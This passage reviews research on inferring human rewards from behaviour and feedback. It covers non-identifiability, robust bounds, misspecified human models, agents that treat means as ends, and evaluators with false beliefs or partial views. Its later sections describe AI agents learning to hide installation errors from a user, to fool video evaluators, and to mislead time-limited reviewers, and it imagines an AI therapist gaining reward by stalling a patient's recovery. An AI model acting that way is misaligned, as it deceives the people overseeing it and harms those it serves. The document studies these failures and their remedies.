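Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler theory, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying the planner *p* to the reward *R* in any compatible pair produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can also turn the policy into a useless pair. One such pair has a reward of 0 and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another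 has a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and a planner that takes the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be. Reversing the reward and the planner of a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is nearly as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible pair is probably much more complex than the useless ones. A sensible pair would have to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more strongly for chocolate than for wine. The pair would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and people's judgements about that vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

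The conjecture is open to challenge. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour in every situation might work through something like goals and biases, just as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses laws and starting positions instead of a long table of positions. The "habit" pair would then have no advantage, because it would need the same program to produce the policy. But simplicity would still not favour the sensible pair by much, and it would not reliably favour it over the reversed pair. Which of these two pairs needs the extra minus signs depends on whether the programming language is built around finding the largest number or the smallest.

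Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's post, notes that the proof applies to Kolmogorov complexity but does not clearly extend to the ways machine learning systems favour simple solutions, though he thinks it suggests those would fail too.

People often agree when they infer each other's preferences and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them would be enough for a machine to infer the rest. Standard methods already make one such assumption by requiring β in the Boltzmann formula to be positive. Rewards of 9, 8 and 0 with β = 1 give exactly the same probabilities as rewards of −9, −8 and 0 with β = −1, so choice data alone cannot exclude the second reading. The argument therefore rules out learning what people want from their behaviour without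 assuming anything about how they pursue it, but it leaves open the possibility of inferring rewards when such assumptions are made.

### Preparing for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, accept that ambiguity will remain and calculate how much error it could cause. They criticise Skalse and colleagues' test for being hard to apply and for giving only a yes or no. Under that test, a data source fails if even one compatible reward function leads to a different result, however small the difference.

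In Lazzati and Metelli's framework, each piece of feedback limits which reward functions are possible, and the functions that satisfy all the limits form the *feasible set*. A loss L(r, x) measures how bad choosing *x* would be if *r* were the true reward. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary function from the feasible set and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the *x* whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. They call that largest loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, the engineer knows to collect more feedback before using the system.

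In the delivery example, the user's choices of route show only that the two legs of the long way add up to 8. Suppose an engineer assumes that the first leg is worth between −6 and 4. At the dead end, a robot that sets out could lose up to 6, while one that stays home could miss out on up to 4. If the robot must choose, it should stay home, which is also the right choice under the underlying reward. Without the engineer's limits, either choice could be arbitrarily bad. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

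Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another for a person. It accepts demonstrations by someone whose behaviour is within a known distance of optimal, and error-free comparisons of routes or of policies. From this feedback it finds the smallest and largest possible differences between the two policies' returns, *m* and *M*. Computing each is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. The best estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. Lazzati and Metelli prove that with enough data the algorithm comes as close to this guarantee as desired, and that the data and computation it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires at least one reward function that satisfies every constraint with a margin.

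One example of the Rob-ReL algorithm uses a simulated three-lane road containing balls, squares and triangles. A person, Alice, values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. One demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of routes are consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL therefore returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

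The actual error was only 0.19, but the range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment gave the algorithm exact knowledge of the policies and the environment, so it illustrates the idea but does not test how well the method works with limited data. Rob-ReL does not choose a policy for the agent, and Lazzati and Metelli leave algorithms for other tasks to future work.

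The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the true reward, and whether it does depends on the human model. If Alice made a mistake in one of her comparisons, the algorithm could exclude her true reward and report a maximum error that is too low.

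## Errors from wrong assumptions about how people choose

An algorithm that rules out Alice's true reward because she made a mistake has a *misspecified* human model, meaning one that does not match how she really behaves. More data can make such an algorithm surer of a wrong answer. This differs from ambiguity, where several reward functions fit the data equally well and the true one remains a candidate however much data the algorithm collects.

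Suppose the user cares about the flower bed, so the shortcut is worth only 6 to them, but they still take it on half of their trips out of habit. The robot assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1, so it expects a user who cares to take the shortcut on 12% of trips and one who doesn't to take it on 73%. If the robot starts with even odds, ten trips split evenly between the routes make it 96% confident that the user does not care, and twenty such trips make it 99.8% confident.

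The problem may not show up as a poor fit. If the robot could choose any penalty for the flower bed, it would settle on 1 instead of 3, because a penalty of 1 makes the two routes equally good and matches the user's choices exactly.

Skalse and Abate list known ways that people depart from the standard models. For example, people seem to discount the future hyperbolically and are often sensitive to risk, while most methods assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk. A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan examine this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

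### Summed reward or regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare two video clips by the total reward in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also take into account where a clip starts and ends. They propose that preferences follow regret, which for a clip with predictable steps is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end)),

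where V is the best return available from a state. Regret is 0 if every action in the clip was optimal. The two human models are then

P(A over B) = σ(sum(A) − sum(B)) and P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

They differ on a pair of clips from the delivery example. One clip shows the robot setting out on the long way and ends at the midpoint. In the other, the robot stays at home.

| | Setting out | Staying home |
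|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 9 | 9 |
| Reward in the clip | −1 | 0 |
| Value at the end | 9 | 0 |
| Regret | 1 | 9 |
| Chance of being preferred, by summed reward | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of being preferred, by regret | 99.97% | 0.03% |

If the user judges by regret and the learner assumes summed reward, the learner will conclude that setting out has a reward 8 higher than staying home, when its true reward is 1 lower. Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one clip shows a car about to crash into a wall and another shows a car escaping with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it ends before the crash.

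To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Participants then compared pairs of short clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Each model's score was its average loss on answers it had not been fitted to. The loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the models gave the answers people actually chose a typical probability of 57% and 54%, so regret was better but neither model predicted individual answers well. More direct evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip came from pairs with the same difference in summed reward. Among these pairs, preferences still correlated with how much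 the van's prospects had improved from start to end (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

The choice of model affected the resulting policies most when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model nearly always did slightly better. The researchers had collected some of the clips solely to help the summed-reward model, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

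Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret is enough to identify the best policies, even if the judge never makes a mistake, whereas error-free preferences based on summed reward are not always enough. However, judging by regret requires knowing what the best behaviour was. The participants had learned the rewards and practised on the grid, which made this easier than it would be in an unfamiliar task. The regret model also assumes that people prefer good decisions to lucky outcomes, so it predicts that they will disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even when the ticket wins.

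### Treating means as ends

A user who prefers to see the robot at the midpoint values that position because of where it leads. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows what can happen when a learner treats this kind of value as a reward for being in the state.

The simplest example has three states. The *common state* has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, which has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move to the *terminal goal*, which has a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest possible average reward per step.

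With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at each goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 every 17 steps, an average of 1.12 per step. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal averages −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

These numbers give each state's value relative to the common state. The terminal goal has a reward of 20 but uses up a step worth 1.12 on average, so its value is 18.88. The instrumental goal has a reward of −1, also uses up a step, and leads to the terminal goal, so its value is −1 − 1.12 + 18.88 = 16.76. If the learner uses these values as rewards, moving on as before earns 16.76 + 18.88 = 35.64 every 17 steps, an average of 2.1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 16.76 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever, and the person gets −1 per step.

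Even partly confusing reward with value can trap the agent. If the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value, a weight of 13% on the value is enough in this example, and a little over 1% is enough when M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight above zero leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof in the extended version, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), shows that for a weight of at least 10%, M above 900 and ε below 1/30 are sufficient.

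Ordinary training on comparisons can produce this confusion. Marklund and colleagues consider people who judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. The learner wrongly assumes that they judge by the rewards alone. If people compare single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward with unlimited data equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, the agent then gets stuck if M is above about 1.08.

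Potential shaping can also reward the agent for reaching valuable states, but it later subtracts what it added, so the agent gains nothing by waiting at the midpoint. The faulty reward lacks this subtraction, so the agent collects the value again at every step.

Regret does include the subtraction. Marklund and colleagues point to later work by Knox and others (2024), who found that using negative regret as the reward preserves the best policies. In the delivery example, the shortcut would then score 0, the long way −1 and staying home −9. But agents in that work did poorly when the learned reward was only approximate. One likely reason is that when the best route scores exactly 0, even a small error can change the order. If the learner overestimated every step by 2, the long way would score 3 and the shortcut 2.

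According to Marklund and colleagues, the danger is greatest where the agent cannot return often to highly rewarding states but can linger in states that lead to them. They cite an agent, trained with a learned reward on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, that stayed indefinitely at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns to reward short periods of resisting a compulsion. A cured patient would no longer provide these periods, so the therapist would earn more reward if the patient never progressed to longer ones.

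The game shows that the problem can occur in practice, but not how common it is. Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition, a weighted average of reward and value, is probably too strict for real systems, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes a possible remedy that assumes people judge clips by rewards plus final value, and learns the reward and the value as separate functions. This should help if people judge that way, but it still relies on an assumption about them.

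### Which errors are harmless

Some wrong assumptions are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) work out which kinds of behaviour a learner can misinterpret and still reach the right conclusions. They prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will still identify the best policies correctly when the person's choices don't follow the exponential formula, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often.

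Suppose the user takes the shortcut 90% of the time and each of the other options 5% of the time. The learner estimates that the shortcut is ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 better than either alternative. It correctly ranks the shortcut first, but it also rates the long way no better than staying home. If the shortcut closed, the robot would have no reason to deliver the parcel, and the user could lose 8.

The full ranking of policies is much easier to disrupt. Among the errors that Skalse and Abate consider, only a wrong value for β always preserves it, because this multiplies every inferred reward by the same amount. This assumes that the person has a single β. If they are careful about some decisions and careless about others, the learner will scale some reward differences more than others. A learner that assumes people always act optimally cannot guarantee the right ranking under any misspecification,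 because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal the ranking.

In these results, a learned ranking is either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the size of the error on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies identically, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions usually score close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model keeps the error below a chosen limit only if the person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward is within that limit of the true one.

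This condition is hard to meet. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including Boltzmann choice, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. For example, a user for whom the three routes are worth 0.009, 0.008 and 0 chooses almost at random when β = 1. A user with the opposite preferences, −0.009, −0.008 and 0, does too, and the two users' probabilities of choosing any given route differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. A disturbance of that size could make the learner mistake one user for the other.

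A similar disturbance hardly matters for a user with the original returns of 9, 8 and 0. If they took the shortcut 72.7% of the time instead of 73.1%, the estimated difference between the routes would fall from 1 to 0.98. The theorem is about the worst case over all reward functions, which here is a person who barely cares which route they take. Excluding small rewards would not restore the guarantee, because a reward function can contain large potentials that cancel out and leave the person almost indifferent.

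The theorem about discounting is more troubling, because nobody knows a person's discount factor exactly. Skalse and Abate show that if the assumed factor differs at all from the true one, no error limit below 0.5 can be guaranteed. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about the effects of actions.

The cause is the ambiguity from potential shaping, which is no longer harmless. Suppose the user doesn't discount but the engineer assumes γ = 0.99. The learner then looks for rewards *x* and *y* for the two legs of the long way such that x + 0.99y = 8. One solution is x = 989.09 and y = −991. Without discounting, these add up to −1.91, so a robot that planned with the user's real discount factor would not deliver once the shortcut closed. With the correct discount factor, every solution would add up to 8.

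Two things limit the damage in practice. First, a learner biased towards small rewards would assign about 4 to each leg, for a total of 8.04. Second, if the robot also plans with γ = 0.99 in the same environment, the two mistakes cancel, and it values the long way at 8 even with the extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't account for this cancellation because it compares the true and learned rewards under the same discount factor. The mistakes would no longer cancel if an engineer later corrected the discount factor or used the reward in a different environment.

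### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also show that, in the worst case, small biases in behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large.

This can happen when a choice is rare. If the delivery user stayed home once in a billion choices instead of once in 11,000, their behaviour would change by less than 0.01 percentage points. But the learner would estimate that the shortcut is 20.4 better than staying home, when the true difference is 9.

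The hopeful result is that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, provided that the model is *strongly log-concave*. This means that as the reward parameters move away from the best fit, the log-probability of the person's choices falls at least as fast as a quadratic curve. A short argument shows why this helps. Let θ\* be the true parameters, θ̂ the best-fitting ones and *c* the minimum curvature. Let E be the average log-probability that the assumed model loses, compared with the person's real choice probabilities, when it has the true reward. Moving from θ̂ to θ\* worsens the fit by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ\*‖². It cannot worsen the fit by more than E, since no model predicts the choices better on average than the real probabilities do. Therefore

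‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ 2E/c.

Suppose the only unknown is the difference in reward between the shortcut and the long way, and the engineer knows it lies between −2 and 2. The curvature is then at least 0.105. If the true difference is 1 but the user takes the shortcut 70% of the time instead of 73%, E is about 0.0024. The formula gives a maximum error of 0.21, and the actual error is 0.15.

The same formula is almost useless for the reward of staying home. The user chooses this option so rarely that the curvature is below 0.0001, and it shrinks further as staying home becomes less attractive.

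Hong and colleagues report that their theory was supported by tests in grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, using simulated data and demonstrations from 10 people. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. Both studies suggest that improving these models is worthwhile even if they will never be perfect.

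Hong and colleagues apply their result to people whose discount factor differs slightly from the assumed one. Skalse and Abate prove that no useful guarantee exists in this case, but the two theorems are compatible because they cover different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues' theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which requires a single best-fitting reward. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing the fit, so this condition excludes the extreme rewards, such as 989.09 and −991, on which Skalse and Abate's theorem depends.

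The groups also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the numerical distance between reward functions, which would be tiny for the two nearly indifferent users with opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate use a measure based on rankings, which gives those users the maximum distance of 1.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best-fitting reward, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity should hold. The objection is serious when the reward model is a neural network that can represent almost any reward function, because it can also represent the shaped ones. An engineer can exclude many of these functions by allowing only a few features, but the model is then useful only if those features can express what the person wants. A reward model that counts only steps and arrivals might satisfy the condition, but a robot using it could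 never learn that the user cares about the flowers.

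## Errors from what the person believes or cannot see

A person who chooses exactly as the robot's human model assumes can still mislead the robot if they are wrong about where the options lead. Suppose the delivery user believes the shortcut loses the parcel one time in five, and losing it gives a reward of −10 instead of the usual 10. In fact, the shortcut never loses one. The user values the shortcut at −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5, compared with 8 for the long way, so with β = 1 they take the long way about 95% of the time.

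A learner that assumes the user knows the shortcut is safe has to attribute these choices to the reward, so it infers that the shortcut is worth 3 less than the long way, when the shortcut is really worth 1 more. If the shortcut crosses the flower bed, the learner may infer a penalty of 4 for trampling flowers. That penalty matches the user's choices perfectly, so neither more data nor a check of the fit would reveal the mistake.

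The robot then takes the long way, with a regret of 1 per trip. It would also avoid flower beds elsewhere, including on routes that the user considers safe. A stronger false belief does more damage. If the user thought half the parcels were lost on the shortcut, they would value the shortcut at −1 and the learner would infer a penalty of 10. If the long way were closed, the robot would then stay home, with a regret of 9.

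### An experiment that changed people's beliefs

Researchers had long assumed that false beliefs affect feedback in this way. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*. They asked 211 people, most of them undergraduates, to plan routes for a character called Elfie, who had to cross a 6-by-12 grid of tiles to reach a cookie without falling into a hole.

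The researchers randomly assigned each participant a grassy or an icy landscape, and later one of two texts to read. One described the ground as stable and the cliff edges as completely safe, and the other described the ground as extremely slippery and sloping towards the cliffs. The goal stayed the same throughout. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they could not correct their beliefs by watching.

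After reading the text, participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a path along the edge. They then gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two paths, dragging points on a planned path to correct it, and placing obstacles that stopped a plan partway and made Elfie replan from there (a version of the off switch). For each kind, the researchers measured caution by how closely the resulting paths resembled the best ones for slippery rather than stable ground. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

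| | Grassy landscape | Icy landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "safe" text on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Effect of one unit of perceived risk on caution | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the text on caution through perceived risk | −0.59 | −0.33 |
| Remaining effect of the text on caution | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the effect through perceived risk exclude zero in both landscapes (−0.92 to −0.29 on grass and −0.55 to −0.15 on ice). Adding the last two rows gives the text's total effect on caution, which is about one standard deviation. Perceived risk accounts for just over half of this effect on grass and a third on ice.

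The rest is harder to interpret, because a single rating on a five-point scale may have missed part of what people believed, or some participants may have taken the text as a hint about which paths to choose. Shaheen and colleagues tried to avoid giving such a hint by describing the ground without telling anyone what to do. The sizes of the two separate effects are also less certain than their total, because the researchers randomised the text but not the perceived risk. An unmeasured trait could have influenced both a participant's rating and their paths, although the analysis controlled for earlier measures of each.

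The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback. An engineer therefore cannot expect to avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections, though a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. Shaheen and colleagues did not fit a reward function to the feedback, and their two texts described extremes. The study therefore shows that beliefs change feedback, but not how much error a subtle misunderstanding would cause in a learned reward.

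Experience might correct some false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious user may never let the agent try the action that would prove them wrong. For example, a user who always steers a delivery robot away from the shortcut will never see it arrive safely by that route.

### Beliefs about what the agent can do

People may also be wrong about the agent itself, and what they believe about it can change their preference even when the reward and the clip stay the same. Suppose the user watches a clip in which the robot sets out on the long way and stops at the midpoint. To judge whether this was a good start, they have to guess what the robot will do next. If they expect it to continue to the door, the clip is worth −1 + 9 = 8 to them, and they prefer it to staying home 99.97% of the time. If they expect it to get stuck at the midpoint, the clip is worth −1, and they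 prefer it only 27% of the time.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) shows that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect the preferences they give. A learner that ignores these beliefs will mistake a difference in what two people think the agent can do for a difference in what they want.

The regret model in the previous section measures every clip against the best possible continuation, as if the agent would act perfectly from then on. If the agent is less capable, judging clips this way can lead to a worse policy. For example, if a gate at the midpoint is too heavy for the robot to open, a judge who assumes perfect behaviour will favour clips that lead to the gate, and the robot will learn to go there and get stuck.

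This is a reason to tell judges what the agent can and cannot do. That information would need regular updates, since training is meant to change what the agent can do.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even someone with accurate general beliefs can misjudge a case they see only part of. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. After installing a graphics driver, the assistant can either skip a second package, CUDA, or install it, with or without a command that discards error messages. A successful installation leaves a message in the log either way, so an empty log means that the assistant either skipped CUDA or failed to install it and hid the error.

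An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of training. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The installation works half the time. When the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so they value an empty log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

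| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.6 |

A standard learner assumes that the user saw everything, so it learns the values in the right-hand column, and the assistant learns to hide errors. With these numbers, hiding errors looks best unless the user believes that more than five in six empty logs come from hidden failures.

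Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where an agent causes the evaluator to overestimate its performance more than the truly best policy would. The definition does not require intent to deceive. Training favours whatever looks good to the person giving the feedback.

The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which an agent gets the evaluator to underestimate its work less but does worse overall. In Lang and colleagues' second example, the assistant installs a package that leaves no message when it succeeds, but it can also print a long log that the user would rather not read. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 6, and the long log lowers that value by 2. If the user believes an empty log means success with probability *p*, a silent success looks worth 6*p* and a success with the long log looks worth 4. Training favours the long log whenever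 *p* is below 2/3, even though the silent installation is better. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

A more suspicious user would discourage hidden errors in the first example but encourage needless logs in the second, so no single level of suspicion solves both problems. Lang and colleagues assume that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that appearances and true returns favour different policies. They prove that, under these assumptions, a policy that looks best but is not must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best.

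An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly from what they saw, would avoid this problem because their estimates of its performance would be right on average. Real evaluators cannot easily keep this knowledge up to date as the agent changes. In the installation example, a 10% suspicion might be accurate at the start of training and far too low once the assistant has learned to hide errors.

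The failure also occurs outside such small examples. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites the example of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The paper also cites work by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which language models trained on human feedback led people with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs.

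### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If a person's beliefs are known, the learner can assign their feedback to the events they thought had happened. Suppose the delivery robot's user is known to expect the shortcut to lose one parcel in five, and each step has a reward of −1. The user's choices show that the long way is worth 8 more than staying home. That route takes two steps, so the reward for arrival is 10. The shortcut is worth 5 more than staying home, so −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2L = 5, and the reward *L* for a lost parcel is −10. The robot has a correct model of the shortcut, in which parcels are never lost, so it can value that route correctly at 9.

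Lang and colleagues build this correction into the Boltzmann model. Let B(s|o) be the probability that an evaluator who sees *o* gives to the course of events *s*, and let G(s) be the return of *s*. With β = 1, the chance of preferring *o* to *o′* becomes

P(o over o′) = σ(Σ B(s|o) G(s) − Σ B(s|o′) G(s)).

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors.

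The correction can fail because even a correct model of the user's beliefs may leave the return ambiguous. A successful CUDA installation produces the same message whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. Suppose a user who sees the message considers both equally likely. Their feedback then determines only the average of the two returns, which is 6. A learner could assign −94 to a success with errors shown and 106 to a success with errors hidden, and still predict all the user's feedback correctly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy in the original environment. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than training that ignores beliefs.

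In the example with the long log, by contrast, the feedback and the known beliefs determine the return up to a constant. In such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues' bound on the error in the return grows as the beliefs come closer to leaving more than a constant undetermined.

#### When the ambiguity vanishes

It is unrealistic to expect people to assign probabilities to every possible course of events. Lang and Forré suppose instead that people think in terms of a few features. If λₖ is the amount of feature *k* that is really present, εₖ is the amount the evaluator believes is present and Rₖ is how much they value it, then

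true return = Σ λₖRₖ, and rating = Σ εₖRₖ.

The learner knows λ and ε, sees the ratings and has to find R.

In one example, an evaluator rates four pieces of code, and the relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Because the evaluator never believes any of the code has a vulnerability, their ratings cannot be used to infer how much they dislike vulnerabilities. A reward function that gives the agent positive reward for adding vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true one.

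A fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator values valid code at 2 and a vulnerability at −5. They rate valid code with a vulnerability at 2 when they miss the problem and at −3 when they spot it. A learner that assumes they notice every vulnerability would fit the average of the two ratings, −0.5, and estimate the vulnerability at −2.5. A learner that accounts for the missed vulnerability would attribute the 2 to validity alone and estimate −5.

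In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of everything the agent could do are weighted sums of the feature combinations that the evaluator believed they saw. This condition is also necessary if the learner knows nothing else about the reward. With prior knowledge, the learner can need fewer observations. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a learner needs ratings of four stories to work out how much a child values four story features. Three ratings are enough if the learner already knows that the child likes scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons.

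A learner can therefore learn from evaluators who make mistakes, provided that they sometimes recognise each kind of problem and the learner knows when they don't. It cannot learn about a kind of flaw that nobody ever notices unless it has other information about it.

Knowing when people overlook something is the hardest requirement. Lang and Forré show that an approximate belief model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large AI model, using its internal activity as the features. A second version of the model would imitate the evaluator's understanding, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical evaluator or comes from an earlier, less capable stage of training. Engineers would learn the reward from the second version's features,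 then apply it to the original model's features.

Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they call imitating the evaluator its most speculative part. A model that can write like an ordinary evaluator may still internally represent a flaw the evaluator would miss. The learner would then attribute the evaluator's approval to the flaw, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

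When nobody knows the person's beliefs, the learner can try to infer them from the same behaviour as the reward. In the delivery example, let *q* be the chance of losing the parcel that the user expects on the shortcut, and let *f* be their dislike of trampling flowers. The shortcut looks worth 9 − 20q − f to them, and their choices show that this equals 5. The robot therefore learns only that

20q + f = 4.

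This equation fits both a user who fears losing one parcel in five and does not mind about the flowers, and a user who has no such fear but does mind about the flowers, with a dislike of 4.

The problem grows quickly with the size of the task. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns for a task with 10 states and 4 actions. A person's choice probabilities provide 10 × 3 = 30 independent numbers. There are 30 unknown rewards even after the learner fixes the reward of one action in each state, and beliefs about where each action leads add 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 probabilities. Behaviour in one environment cannot determine all these unknowns without further assumptions.

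Economists often assume that people's beliefs are correct, which they call rational expectations, but this rules out the errors discussed here. One can instead treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated how professional tennis players thought the direction of their serve affected their chances of winning a game. It was reasonable to assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and the study also restricted the form that the beliefs could take. An assistant can rarely treat the reward as known, because that is what it is trying to find out.

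Observing the person in another situation can help if it changes how the belief affects their choice but leaves their reward the same. Suppose the user also walks to the door without a parcel. They have nothing to lose on the shortcut, so only the flowers and the extra step matter. A user who doesn't mind about the flowers will take the shortcut on 73% of these walks, while one whose dislike is 4 will take it on only 5%. Once the robot knows *f*, it can find *q* from the equation. This works because the robot can safely assume that the user's fear concerns parcels and that their feelings about flowers stay the same. The robot could also ask the user what they expect to happen on the shortcut.

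Bayesian methods deal with the ambiguity by starting from assumptions about which beliefs and rewards are likely. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, describes one called GeReL, which estimates a person's beliefs and rewards from their ratings of a robot. It assumes that people give higher ratings when the robot acts as they would expect, given their own goals and their beliefs about what its actions do. Gong tested it in a simulated grid on an evaluator who believed the up and down commands were reversed. GeReL's error in the reward was 12.2, compared with 26.7 for a version that assumed the evaluator's beliefs were correct. That version learned roughly the opposite of the true preferences.

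Gong also ran a study in which people recruited online rated a robot that fetches coffee and can carry an umbrella in the rain, at the risk of spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a wheeled one, with 12 valid participants in each. The humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee, but the group that saw it expected more spills than the other group (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also said they cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). GeReL inferred the same difference in concern from the ratings, while the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite.

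The result illustrates the danger well, but the groups were small and one survey question was the only check on the learned reward. That question may also have measured a belief, since people might care more about a humanoid getting wet because they think rain would damage it. Gong describes this kind of false belief elsewhere, in a user who doesn't know that a delivery robot is waterproof.

Gong acknowledges that the solution is not unique and that adding beliefs makes the ambiguity worse. He argues that Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result does not apply directly, because GeReL assumes a known model of how people turn their goals and beliefs into ratings. This assumption rules out some explanations but leaves more than one. The choice among the rest depends on GeReL's prior assumptions, so the answer can be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

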